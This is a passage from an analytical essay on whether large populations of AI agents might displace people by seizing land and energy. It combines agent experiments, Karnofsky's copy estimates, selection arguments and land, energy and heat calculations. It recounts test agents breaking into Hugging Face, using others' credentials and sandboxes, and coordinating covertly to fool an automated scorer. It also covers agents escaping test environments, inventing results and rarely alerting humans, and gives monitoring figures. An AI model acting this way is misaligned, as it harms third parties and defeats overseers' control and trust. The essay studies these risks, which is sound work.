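A simpler explanation is that language models continue whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. This prompt told agents they could "attack and kill" others and asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings. The result may also be partly luck, since all the rates are consistent with six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one.

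Another of their experiments counts against a general survival instinct. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and warned them that entering the zone would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, although Gemini 2.5 Pro killed a neighbour to stay alive in half of the scarcity trials.

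The longer simulations are more relevant to premise 3 because they show what agents do once they have enough. Where energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. In a separate simulation with a population limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down after they had gathered plenty and reached the limit, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The contrast suggests that whether an agent stops at "enough" depends on the model as well as on what energy can be used for, though these models are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

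### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which does AI safety research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

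The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant them to work in isolation. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service.

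About 1,200 agents later exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but they had already worked out how to produce the proof. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any proof obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by handing in the proof, without the attack.

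An AI system labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, allowing more than one motive per agent. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or login credentials more broadly. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The agents clearly sought resources beyond their task. They used other people's credentials and got into someone else's rented cloud sandbox, so this is a documented case of agents using computing power that nobody had given them. They seem to have entered the sandbox more for its freer internet access than for its processing power. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also obtained administrator-level control of one of Hugging Face's computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

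Each agent had a limited goal, which was to pass a single test on a fixed budget. Agents that couldn't finish kept looking for anything that might help, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to their peers. This is close to what Omohundro predicted for a single agent, but in a group. The earlier objection, that agents whose goals finish by Friday have little use for general-purpose resources, therefore holds only if the agents can reach those goals.

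However, many of the agents shared their discoveries freely, and some risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One worried about giving up a very large remaining budget but agreed after other agents urged it to. This is more generosity than one would expect if every agent accumulated resources separately.

Concern for outsiders had much less effect. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to join. Another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the attack. A third vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

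But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent considering alerting a human, and none of those agents tried. In the inequality behind premise 5, these agents seem to have given other people's interests some weight, but rarely enough to outweigh a speculative chance of passing a test.

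The test's design explains part of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat. Agents on the board also gave one another assignments, and one researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have encouraged them to accept these assignments.

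The prompt does not explain the incident, because the instructions allowed the use of only the specified flaw and said any other approach would fail. The incident follows the same pattern as the credits task, where agents were far more likely to break the rules once they could no longer succeed honestly.

The findings also warrant some caution. Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to interpret what they read charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents were sometimes deceptive.

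### A by-product in the strict sense

The agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately because they thought it would help them, so the break-in was a means to their goal. In that respect, it was more like Thorstad's bank robbery than the dam that floods an anthill. OpenAI calls the models' actions "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test, which fits everyday usage but not the sense that the displacement argument requires.

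A smaller event a week earlier is a better match. Agents in a previous round of testing had been using the shared internal service so heavily that it became unavailable on 4 July. Nothing suggests that they were trying to shut it down, and they relied on it themselves. They had also broken into the service, so their use of it was not innocent, but the outage was a side effect. OpenAI replaced the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.

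### How far this is from land and energy

The agents took credits in invented companies, units of energy on a simulated grid and, in the one real attack, credentials, files and the use of other people's computers. This is far from taking the land or energy that people live on, and nobody lost food, water, a home or electricity. The agents had no machines to build or defend anything with, and they ran entirely on computers that people owned and could switch off.

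None of the agents showed the open-ended drive for resources that premise 3 needs in its strongest form, either. They mostly sought resources when stuck on a task, and those resources had some connection, however far-fetched, to finishing it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that agents will sometimes take what belongs to others if it seems useful. We can learn very little from it about what an agent would do with years to work and a goal that no amount of resources could complete.

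Agents have misbehaved in other cases besides the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder, an earlier METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or inventing results. Most of the kinds of misbehaviour in the report have little to do with acquiring resources, but they are relevant to how well people can direct and supervise agents.

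People were also slow to step in. OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity that led it to the cause. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

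## What changes when there are very many agents

Most objections to premise 3 concern what a typical agent would do. If most agents had modest goals, deadlines or scruples, most would leave alone the resources people live on. This is less reassuring in a very large population, because a rare kind of agent can become common and small demands can add up.

### How many there could be

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and its owner can copy the finished system like any other file. The best-known estimate of how many copies could run is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He imagined the first system able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and asked how many copies its developer could run with the computing power used to train it.

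Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that chips carry out. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second it runs, which gives

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, or more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. If the training had taken only 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once.

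The estimate depends entirely on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the system and the computing power needed to run a copy. Nobody has measured either, because no such system existed in 2022. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure and leaving the training figure unchanged would give about 30 million copies, though he says that using her central assumptions throughout would give more than 300 million. The calculation also ignores memory, which chips need as well as processing power. But he treats the result as a starting point and thinks there could quickly be billions of copies, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

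The post is about AIs that join forces to defeat humanity on purpose. The by-product argument can use the head count without that assumption.

The numbers reported so far are much smaller. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, or over 30,000 according to Bloomberg's Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That is about a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's estimate, or 13 doublings short of it, but it covers only one platform at one company. OpenAI reported in September, without giving a count, that its researchers often run several coding agents at once and that their total use is rising rapidly. Today's agents are also less capable than the ones Karnofsky imagined,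 and Anthropic found no part of its research where Claude worked entirely without people.

### Selection among agents

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule the world. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, turned the idea into an argument about AI agents. Natural selection, he argues, needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out and which do not mention genes:

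- **Variation:** individuals differ. AI agents could differ in their goals, their planning ability and the limits that users put on them.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers build new systems from old ones, and agents can also imitate each other.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. Companies will make more use of agents that get better results.

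In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, and a few tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the weaker rule may rarely break the law, but it has all the others' options and some extra ones, so it will tend to do better. Rivals then copy it. He calls such agents "selfish", meaning only that they act in ways that help them spread at others' expense. Like a liver fluke, they can do this without a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and uses the word more broadly, counting an AI as selfish if it helps people build cleverer AIs that happen to be harder for humans to understand.

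Hendrycks supports his claim that selection isn't limited to living things with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in any population. If copies are faithful, it is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average of w

Here z is the trait, w is the factor by which an individual multiplies in one period, and the covariance, Cov, measures how much z and w rise and fall together. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents double their resources every period and the other 99 per cent keep the same amount. Let z be 1 for the agents that expand and 0 for the rest, and weight each agent by its resources. The average of w is 1.01, and the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Dividing the covariance by the average shows that the expanding agents' share of resources rises by about 0.98 percentage points, from 1 to 1.98 per cent.

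That is a small change, but it compounds. If all the agents together start with 100 units of resources, the totals are as follows.

| Periods | Expanding agents | Restrained agents | Expanding agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 6 | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 91% |

The expanding group catches up with the others when 2ⁿ = 99, after about 6.6 doublings. Making such agents rarer delays this only a little. If they started with a millionth of the resources instead of a hundredth, they would still overtake the others after about 20 doublings.

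The example assumes that the agents can expand into unclaimed resources. By the time the two groups hold equal resources, the agents' total has almost doubled. If only 50 more units were available, the expanding agents could not get beyond about a third of the total without taking resources from the restrained ones.

### What selection adds to the argument

Critics of premise 3 may be right about most agents. Gallow's agent that fetches a quart of milk has no use for a power station, and Sharadin's agent already has nearly all the power it needs. But the agents that later hold most of the resources may be unlike most agents at the start, because an agent with a limited task stops when the task ends and frees its chips for other work, while an agent with an open-ended goal keeps running.

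Selection also works even if no agent reasons that resources would be useful. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), objects that the argument from instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together. Selection doesn't depend on those assumptions, because an agent that expanded through a quirk of its training would spread as well as one that had worked out the advantages of expanding.

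Premise 2 is harder to derive from selection. Agents that expand do not necessarily ignore people, and how strongly selection works against caring depends on how much caring slows an agent down. Suppose every agent expands, but 99 per cent of them leave humans some room and therefore grow by 95 per cent each period instead of 100 per cent. The other 1 per cent would need about 180 periods to overtake them. No population could go on nearly doubling for that long, so concern for people that slowed growth this little could survive until growth stopped, though concern that slowed it much more probably could not.

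### People choose what to copy

Boudry and Friederich give the most detailed criticism in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish agents would follow. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet breeders selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and are unlikely to breed a dog that attacks people. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. They argue that AI systems are more like dogs than wild animals, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and making slightly different copies of itself.

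They add that AI systems don't descend from one another as animals do. Natural selection works best on small changes passed from parent to offspring, whereas companies borrow features from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Copying alone isn't enough for much evolution either. Most computer viruses barely evolve because they multiply without varying, and the same would be true of 300 million identical agents.

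Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might select AI systems for deadliness. They are more hopeful about ordinary competition, and point out that aircraft and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries. But airline passengers have an interest in choosing a safe airline, while people displaced by AI agents might be neither the agents' owners nor their customers, and would then have no say in which agents a company chose to use more. In Hendrycks's example too, people choose the agents with the weaker rule.

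An agent could also pretend to be obedient so that people would copy it. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would already need selfish goals to do this, so deception cannot explain how selection produces selfishness. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it does not address an agent that picked up a bad goal in training, and they say their argument does not rule out other disasters involving deceptive AI.

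They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. But they expect even feral systems, if very intelligent, to plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. A single dominant AI might manage this. In a large population, each agent could plan its own future and still be outcompeted by others that planned to expand faster.

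For now, people do choose. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) reported a METR review that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. Human choice is therefore a strong objection to the selection argument today, but it gets weaker as people have less time for each decision and hand more decisions to agents.

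### Copies with the same goals

If most agents are copies of a few models, they will share most of their goals, so selection will have little variation to act on. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and fitness, which measures the effect of selection, is zero when every agent has the same trait.

Shared goals change the kind of risk more than its average size. Take 30,000 agents, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being expansionist. If their dispositions are independent, the chance that at least one is expansionist is

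1 − (0.9999)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

and on average there will be three. If instead they are exact copies with a single disposition between them, there is only a one in 10,000 chance that any are expansionist, but in that case all 30,000 are. The average is again three. Copying therefore replaces a small problem that is almost certain with a very large one that is unlikely, and in the unlikely case no restrained agents remain to resist.

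Real agents fall somewhere in between. Hendrycks expects companies to customise a general model for their own purposes, with different goals and limits. Even without customisation, the Gemini models in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tests took the forbidden shortcut in only some runs. But selection needs differences that carry over to later agents. If an agent grabs extra computing power because its task was unusually hard, a fresh copy with an easier task may not. The difference would carry over if the agent passed on its notes or instructions, or if other agents imitated it, as agents did on the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

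### Agents that police other agents

At the start of the worked example, the restrained agents have 99 times the resources of the expanding ones. If they used even part of this to find expanding agents and stop them, the outcome could be very different. Suppose that the expanding agents double their resources each period and the others then confiscate a fraction d of what they hold. Their resources change by a factor of

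2 × (1 − d)

which is below 1 whenever d is more than a half. If the police confiscate 60 per cent, the expanding group shrinks by a fifth every period. If they confiscate 40 per cent, it grows by a fifth and overtakes the restrained agents after about 25 periods. The police do not have to catch everyone, but they must keep up with the growth, and it is much easier to do so early.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers a related objection, that a balance of power would prevent disaster if many companies and governments had AI. He replies that this doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of each side. This is true, but it assumes that the AIs are all on the same side. It doesn't address what would happen if most of them were on ours, in which case Yudkowsky allowed that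 friendly AIs might protect people.

A bigger difficulty is that restrained agents are not necessarily vigilant. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk has no reason to investigate its neighbours. In the Hugging Face incident, very few agents even considered alerting a human. Somebody has to assign agents to police the others and give them enough computing power to do it, so the police may have to grow as fast as the population they watch. If the policing agents are copies of the same model, they may also overlook the same things.

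Mint says that every action Anthropic's agents take on its internal platform first passes through an automated monitor. In August the system analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. Another system reviews what agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. Roughly 50 of those transcripts reach a human. These figures show that one company can check every action of 30,000 agents, but they do not measure how much the monitors missed, and they cover only agents on the company's own platform.

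### Small demands that add up

A large population can also do harm when none of its members is expanding. For example, a river might supply 100 units of water a day to a town that needs 40. Upstream, 100,000 agents might run on machines that each use 0.0007 units a day for cooling. Together they would take 70 units and leave the town 10 short. Stopping any one agent would make up less than 0.01% of the shortfall.

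Each agent could give the town's survival some weight and still carry on, because its own share of the damage is too small to notice and the shortage would remain if it stopped. Farmers have drained marshes on much the same reasoning. In OpenAI's testing in July 2026, agents similarly overloaded a shared service they all relied on. Boudry and Friederich reject the argument from blind selection, but they also accept that competition between companies can produce results that no company intended.

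The number of agents matters to the objection from limited goals, the strongest objection to premise 3. Total demand for a resource is the number of agents multiplied by what each one uses, and deadlines and modest goals limit only what each one uses. If a company runs 300 million agents on week-long errands and replaces each agent as it finishes, its demand for electricity stays about the same, even though no agent wants anything after its own errand is done.

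However, somebody has to keep starting new agents. As long as people do that, they can also stop, and the harm is much like ordinary pollution or overfishing, which governments can limit with quotas. The harm fits the by-product argument only if people have lost effective control over the number of agents (premise 1) or if nobody acts on the total (premise 6).

Tests that examine one agent at a time would not reveal such a problem, because each agent would pass. Anthropic says its monitoring also looks for behaviour that develops gradually across many agents. But a company can see only its own agents, and if ten companies drew water from the same river, each might find its own use modest. To detect a shortage in advance, someone would have to add up the use of all ten.

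## How much land, power and heat the agents would need

The river example used made-up numbers, but real figures exist for electricity, solar farms and the Earth's heat balance. These real figures allow a rough test of premise 4, that what the agents seek includes what humans live on.

### The energy in bodies and plants

Human bodies would add almost nothing to an agent's supply of matter, and they would be worth little as fuel. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* puts the energy in the fat and protein of a 66-kilogram man at 143,771 kilocalories, or about 167 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that heat is worth about 17 dollars, which is probably less than it would cost to catch him.

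If humanity's 400 million tonnes (4 × 10¹¹ kilograms) stored as much energy per kilogram as that man, the total would be

(6 × 10⁸ J ÷ 66 kg) × 4 × 10¹¹ kg ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ J

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), a study of how growing energy use could overheat a planet, gives the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere as 1,360 watts per square metre. Half the Earth is always dark and most of the rest faces the Sun at an angle, so the average over the whole surface is a quarter of this, or 340 watts per square metre. The surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the total is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or joules per second. At that rate, sunlight takes 21 seconds to deliver as much energy as all human bodies contain. Only about half of it reaches the ground, where delivering the same amount takes about 42 seconds.

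Plants store far more energy. They contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon. Carbon makes up 52 per cent of dry wood, according to *Combustion versus Gasification in Power- and Biomass-to-X Processes*, and a kilogram of wood gives off 19.6 million joules when burned, according to *NIR Spectroscopy for Non-Destructive Prediction of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon. If all plants burned like wood, they would yield

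4.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 3.8 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 1.7 × 10²² J

This equals the sunlight that strikes the whole planet in a little over a day. Most plants grow on land, which covers 29 per cent of the surface, and the ground there receives the same amount in about eight days.

Soares once estimated from memory that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. The figures above give a similar ratio of about eight, since a square metre holds about 115 million joules in plants and receives about 15 million a day from the sun. An agent would get less in practice, because living plants are wet and drying them takes energy.

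Soares's ratio is about right, but in a year sunlight delivers almost 50 times as much energy to the ground as the plants on it contain. So the argument should rest on the sunlit land that living things occupy, and Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms emphasizes the less valuable resource.

### The land that data centres use today

Data centres themselves take up little land. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured three American sites from satellite images. Colossus 1, in Memphis, covers 0.39 square kilometres. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres, and its main buildings take up only a tenth of that. The largest site planned in the United States, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, will cover about 11 square kilometres.

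These campuses are much larger than older ones. *Compute at Scale* (2023) put the average campus at about 0.01 square kilometres and the largest at 0.7, so Hyperion will be more than 15 times the size of the largest of those. But ten thousand Hyperions would cover only 110,000 square kilometres, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's farmland.

Supplying the electricity can take much more land than the data centre campus itself, so *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) separates direct from indirect land use. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

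To find out how much land solar farms need, Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, drew outlines around nearly all the large ones built in the United States between 2007 and 2019. A typical farm whose panels turn to follow the Sun produces 0.97 gigawatt-hours per hectare each year, or 97 per square kilometre. Supplying all the world's data centres from such farms would therefore take

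485,000 GWh ÷ 97 GWh per km² = 5,000 km²

This is about one ten-thousandth of the world's 48 million square kilometres of farmland. The estimate leaves out the land needed for batteries, power lines and making the panels, and less sunny countries would need more land. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar figure of 6,900 square kilometres, based on the land needed for the present mix of power sources. It uses a slightly lower estimate of electricity use, 448 terawatt-hours.

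Suppose that each of Karnofsky's 300 million copies drew one kilowatt, including cooling. Together they would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year and need about 27,000 square kilometres of solar farms, which is less than a thousandth of the world's farmland. The solar farms would cover a tenth of that farmland only if there were more than 50 billion such agents. So a population as large as Karnofsky's would not displace people from the land just by running. The threat to farmland comes from further growth, or from the mines, factories and robots that the agents might also build.

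### Ten doublings

A tenth of the world's farmland is 4.8 million square kilometres, which is 960 times the area that would be needed to power today's data centres. Their electricity use would have to double about ten times to need that much land, since ten doublings is a 1,024-fold increase. Using Aczel and colleagues' larger starting area reduces the number of doublings from 9.9 to 9.4.

The world could lose a tenth of its farmland without anyone starving, because most farmland feeds livestock and people could eat less meat. But the next tenth would be lost much faster than the first, and after only 13.2 doublings from today the agents would need as much land as all the world's farmland.

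The number of years depends on the growth rate. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* says data-centre electricity use grew by 12 per cent a year over the five years to 2024. The agency's newer report says it grew in 2025 by 17 per cent overall and by 50 per cent at sites that specialise in AI. The capacity of "AI factories", data centres designed for AI, has more than tripled in 18 months. The table shows what would happen if all data centres kept growing at each of these rates and ran entirely on solar farms built on farmland.

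| Growth rate | Doubling time | A tenth of farmland | All farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% a year | 6.1 years | 61 years | 81 years |
| 17% a year | 4.4 years | 44 years | 58 years |
| 50% a year | 1.7 years | 17 years | 23 years |
| Tripling every 18 months | 11 months | 9 years | 13 years |

The last two rows apply the growth of AI sites to all data centres. Aczel and colleagues estimate that AI uses only about a fifth of data-centre electricity. Starting from that smaller base adds 2.3 doublings, which take about four years at 50 per cent growth and two years at the fastest rate.

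None of the rows is a forecast. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is one doubling in five years, and reports shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections. After ten doublings, data centres would use about two and a half times as much energy as humanity now gets from all sources. People could hardly build that much in ten or twenty years with anything like today's workforce. Agents that ran their own mines, factories and robots might be able to, but the pace would then depend more on how fast those robots worked than on the recent growth of data centres.

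Efficiency gains may not reduce these needs much either. The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA, but total use still rose because people ran more tasks and more demanding ones. Better chips could let an agent with a fixed job use less land, but an agent with an open-ended goal would more likely keep the land and do more computing.

Better solar panels would only slightly delay a shortage of farmland. Berkeley Lab's *Utility-scale PV’s power (MW/acre) and energy (MWh/acre) density have improved significantly* (2022) reports that output per acre rose by 25 to 33 per cent between 2011 and 2019. Another improvement of that size would offset less than half a doubling in electricity demand. The choice of fuel matters more. According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a United Nations press release, switching from coal to bioenergy can multiply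 the land needed for electricity by a hundred, the same effect as more than six doublings in demand.

The agents also would not have to use farmland. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, has plenty of sun and feeds very few people. But agents that started there would fill it after just under 11 doublings, and the next doubling would require a second Sahara. Using deserts first would therefore protect farmland for a long time at today's growth rates, but only for about a decade if demand doubled every year.

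### When waste heat becomes dangerous

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20.5 terawatts. Nearly all of it became heat, about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam compare this figure with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gas emissions add by trapping heat. Agents that burned gas or coal would therefore do far more damage through carbon dioxide than through waste heat. The calculation below assumes the agents have stopped using fossil fuels.

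To turn extra heat into a temperature, we need to know how strongly the climate responds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 K. (One kelvin, or K, is the same size as one degree Celsius.) That works out at roughly 0.8 K for each watt per square metre. If waste heat has the same effect, the power that causes a given warming ΔT is

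power = (ΔT ÷ 0.8) × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ watts

For 2 K, this gives 2.5 watts per square metre, or about 1,300 terawatts, which is 62 times present energy use. For 6 K, it gives about 3,800 terawatts, or 187 times present use.

Balbi and Lingam use a simpler formula. In their model the planet warms until it gives off as much heat as it receives, and for small changes

ΔT ÷ T ≈ Q ÷ (S × (1 − A))

Here T is the Earth's average temperature, 288 K, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the 1,360 watts of incoming sunlight, and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. This gives only 0.3 K for each watt per square metre, because it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam say that their figures probably underestimate the warming. When they applied the formula to waste heat in America and Western Europe, it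 gave 0.36 K, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 K. The two methods give these limits:

| Warming | Multiple of present energy use, with feedbacks | Without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 K | about 60 | about 165 |
| 6 K | about 190 | about 500 |
| 12 K | about 370 | about 1,000 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 K because one set of ecological models suggests that rapid warming of that size could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Other research suggests that warming of 12 K would leave large parts of the Earth too hot for placental mammals, including humans. The oceans warm slowly, so the full effect would come some time after the agents reached these levels of power use.

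World energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, it would reach the 2 K limit in about 210 years and the 6 K limit in about 260. Data centres growing at 17 per cent a year would reach 2 K by themselves in 64 years, or 14.5 doublings. Shortly before that, the solar farms powering them would cover an area as large as all the world's farmland. If agents relied on solar power and built on farmland, land would therefore run short before heat became the main problem.

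### Why solar power adds less heat

A nuclear reactor, whether fission or fusion, releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel, so all of that energy is extra heat for the Earth. A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so the energy turns into heat in a data centre instead of in a field.

Solar power still adds some heat, because panels are darker than most ground. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on land that reflects 30 of them. A perfectly black panel on the same spot would reflect none, so the Earth would absorb 30 more watts. If the panel turned all 100 watts into electricity, the extra heat would be 0.3 watts for each watt of useful power. Balbi and Lingam give this ratio for an ideal panel, compared with about 1 for nuclear and fossil energy.

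Real panels have a smaller advantage. A panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would produce 20 watts and still add 30 watts of heat, or 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A typical reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so it adds about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On these figures, solar farms add about half as much heat as reactors for the same electricity, and better panels would widen the gap.

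Solar panels add less heat when they cover forests or crops than when they cover sand, because forests and crops are darker. Agents that built in pale deserts to avoid farmland would therefore spare people's food but warm the planet slightly more. Balbi and Lingam also warn that large solar farms can have complicated regional effects, including cooling in some places.

### Reactors, platforms at sea and orbit

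Nuclear power would greatly reduce the land that agents need. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. A solar farm would need about 80 square kilometres to produce as much, while a nuclear site usually takes up only a few. About 61 such reactors could supply all of today's data centres, and at four square kilometres each they would cover about 250 square kilometres.

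The disadvantage of nuclear power is its heat, which would limit the agents before land did. Since a reactor gives off about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, data centres that ran on nuclear power would warm the Earth by 2 K after 12.9 doublings instead of 14.5. By then there would be roughly 470,000 reactors, on an area equal to about 4 per cent of farmland. People would still have nearly all their fields, but some would be getting too hot to farm. Fusion would have the same problem unless it turned much more of its heat into electricity.

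The sea covers 71 per cent of the Earth, so floating solar farms and data centres could spare farmland altogether, and seawater would make cooling easier. Panels would also add less heat there than in a desert, because open water already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it. But large areas of panels would shade the plankton that fish depend on, which could harm people who fish for a living. Reactors at sea would also warm the planet as much as reactors on land.

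Only moving the computing off the Earth would avoid the heat limit. A data centre in orbit can draw power from sunlight that would have missed the planet, radiate its heat into space and send down only its results. Balbi and Lingam point out that collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power to data centres on the ground would warm the surface, because it brings in energy the Earth would not otherwise have received. Agents that moved their computing into orbit might still keep mines, factories and launch sites on the ground.

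### Local and global effects

Some side effects of computing are local. A team led by University of Cambridge researchers found that the land surface around data centres warmed by 2°C on average and by up to 9.1°C, according to The Independent's *Data centers are creating ‘heat islands’ on land around them* (2026). They estimated that this warming affects more than 340 million people. Dezeen, a design magazine, says the team studied 6,733 data centres and found effects up to 10 kilometres away.

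Waste heat can't explain much of the warming at that distance. Even if those 6,733 sites used all the electricity of the world's data centres, each would draw about 8 megawatts. Spread over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, that is less than 0.03 watts per square metre, while sunlight at the ground averages about 170. Some of the warming probably comes from roofs and tarmac replacing plants, or from other buildings that went up nearby. The team measured the temperature of the land surface, which can get much hotter than the air above it.

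Electricity and water can run short locally as well. UNRIC reports that data centres used 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban households, and that the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres are drawing on water supplies during long droughts. UNRIC also mentions Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The data centre planned there had not yet been built, so it did not cause the shortage, though it might have made a later one worse.

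Global totals reveal little about these problems, because water elsewhere would not help a town whose river is nearly dry. Aczel and colleagues estimate the water footprint of data centres' electricity at 4.5 trillion litres in 2025, roughly a thousandth of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and wells each year.

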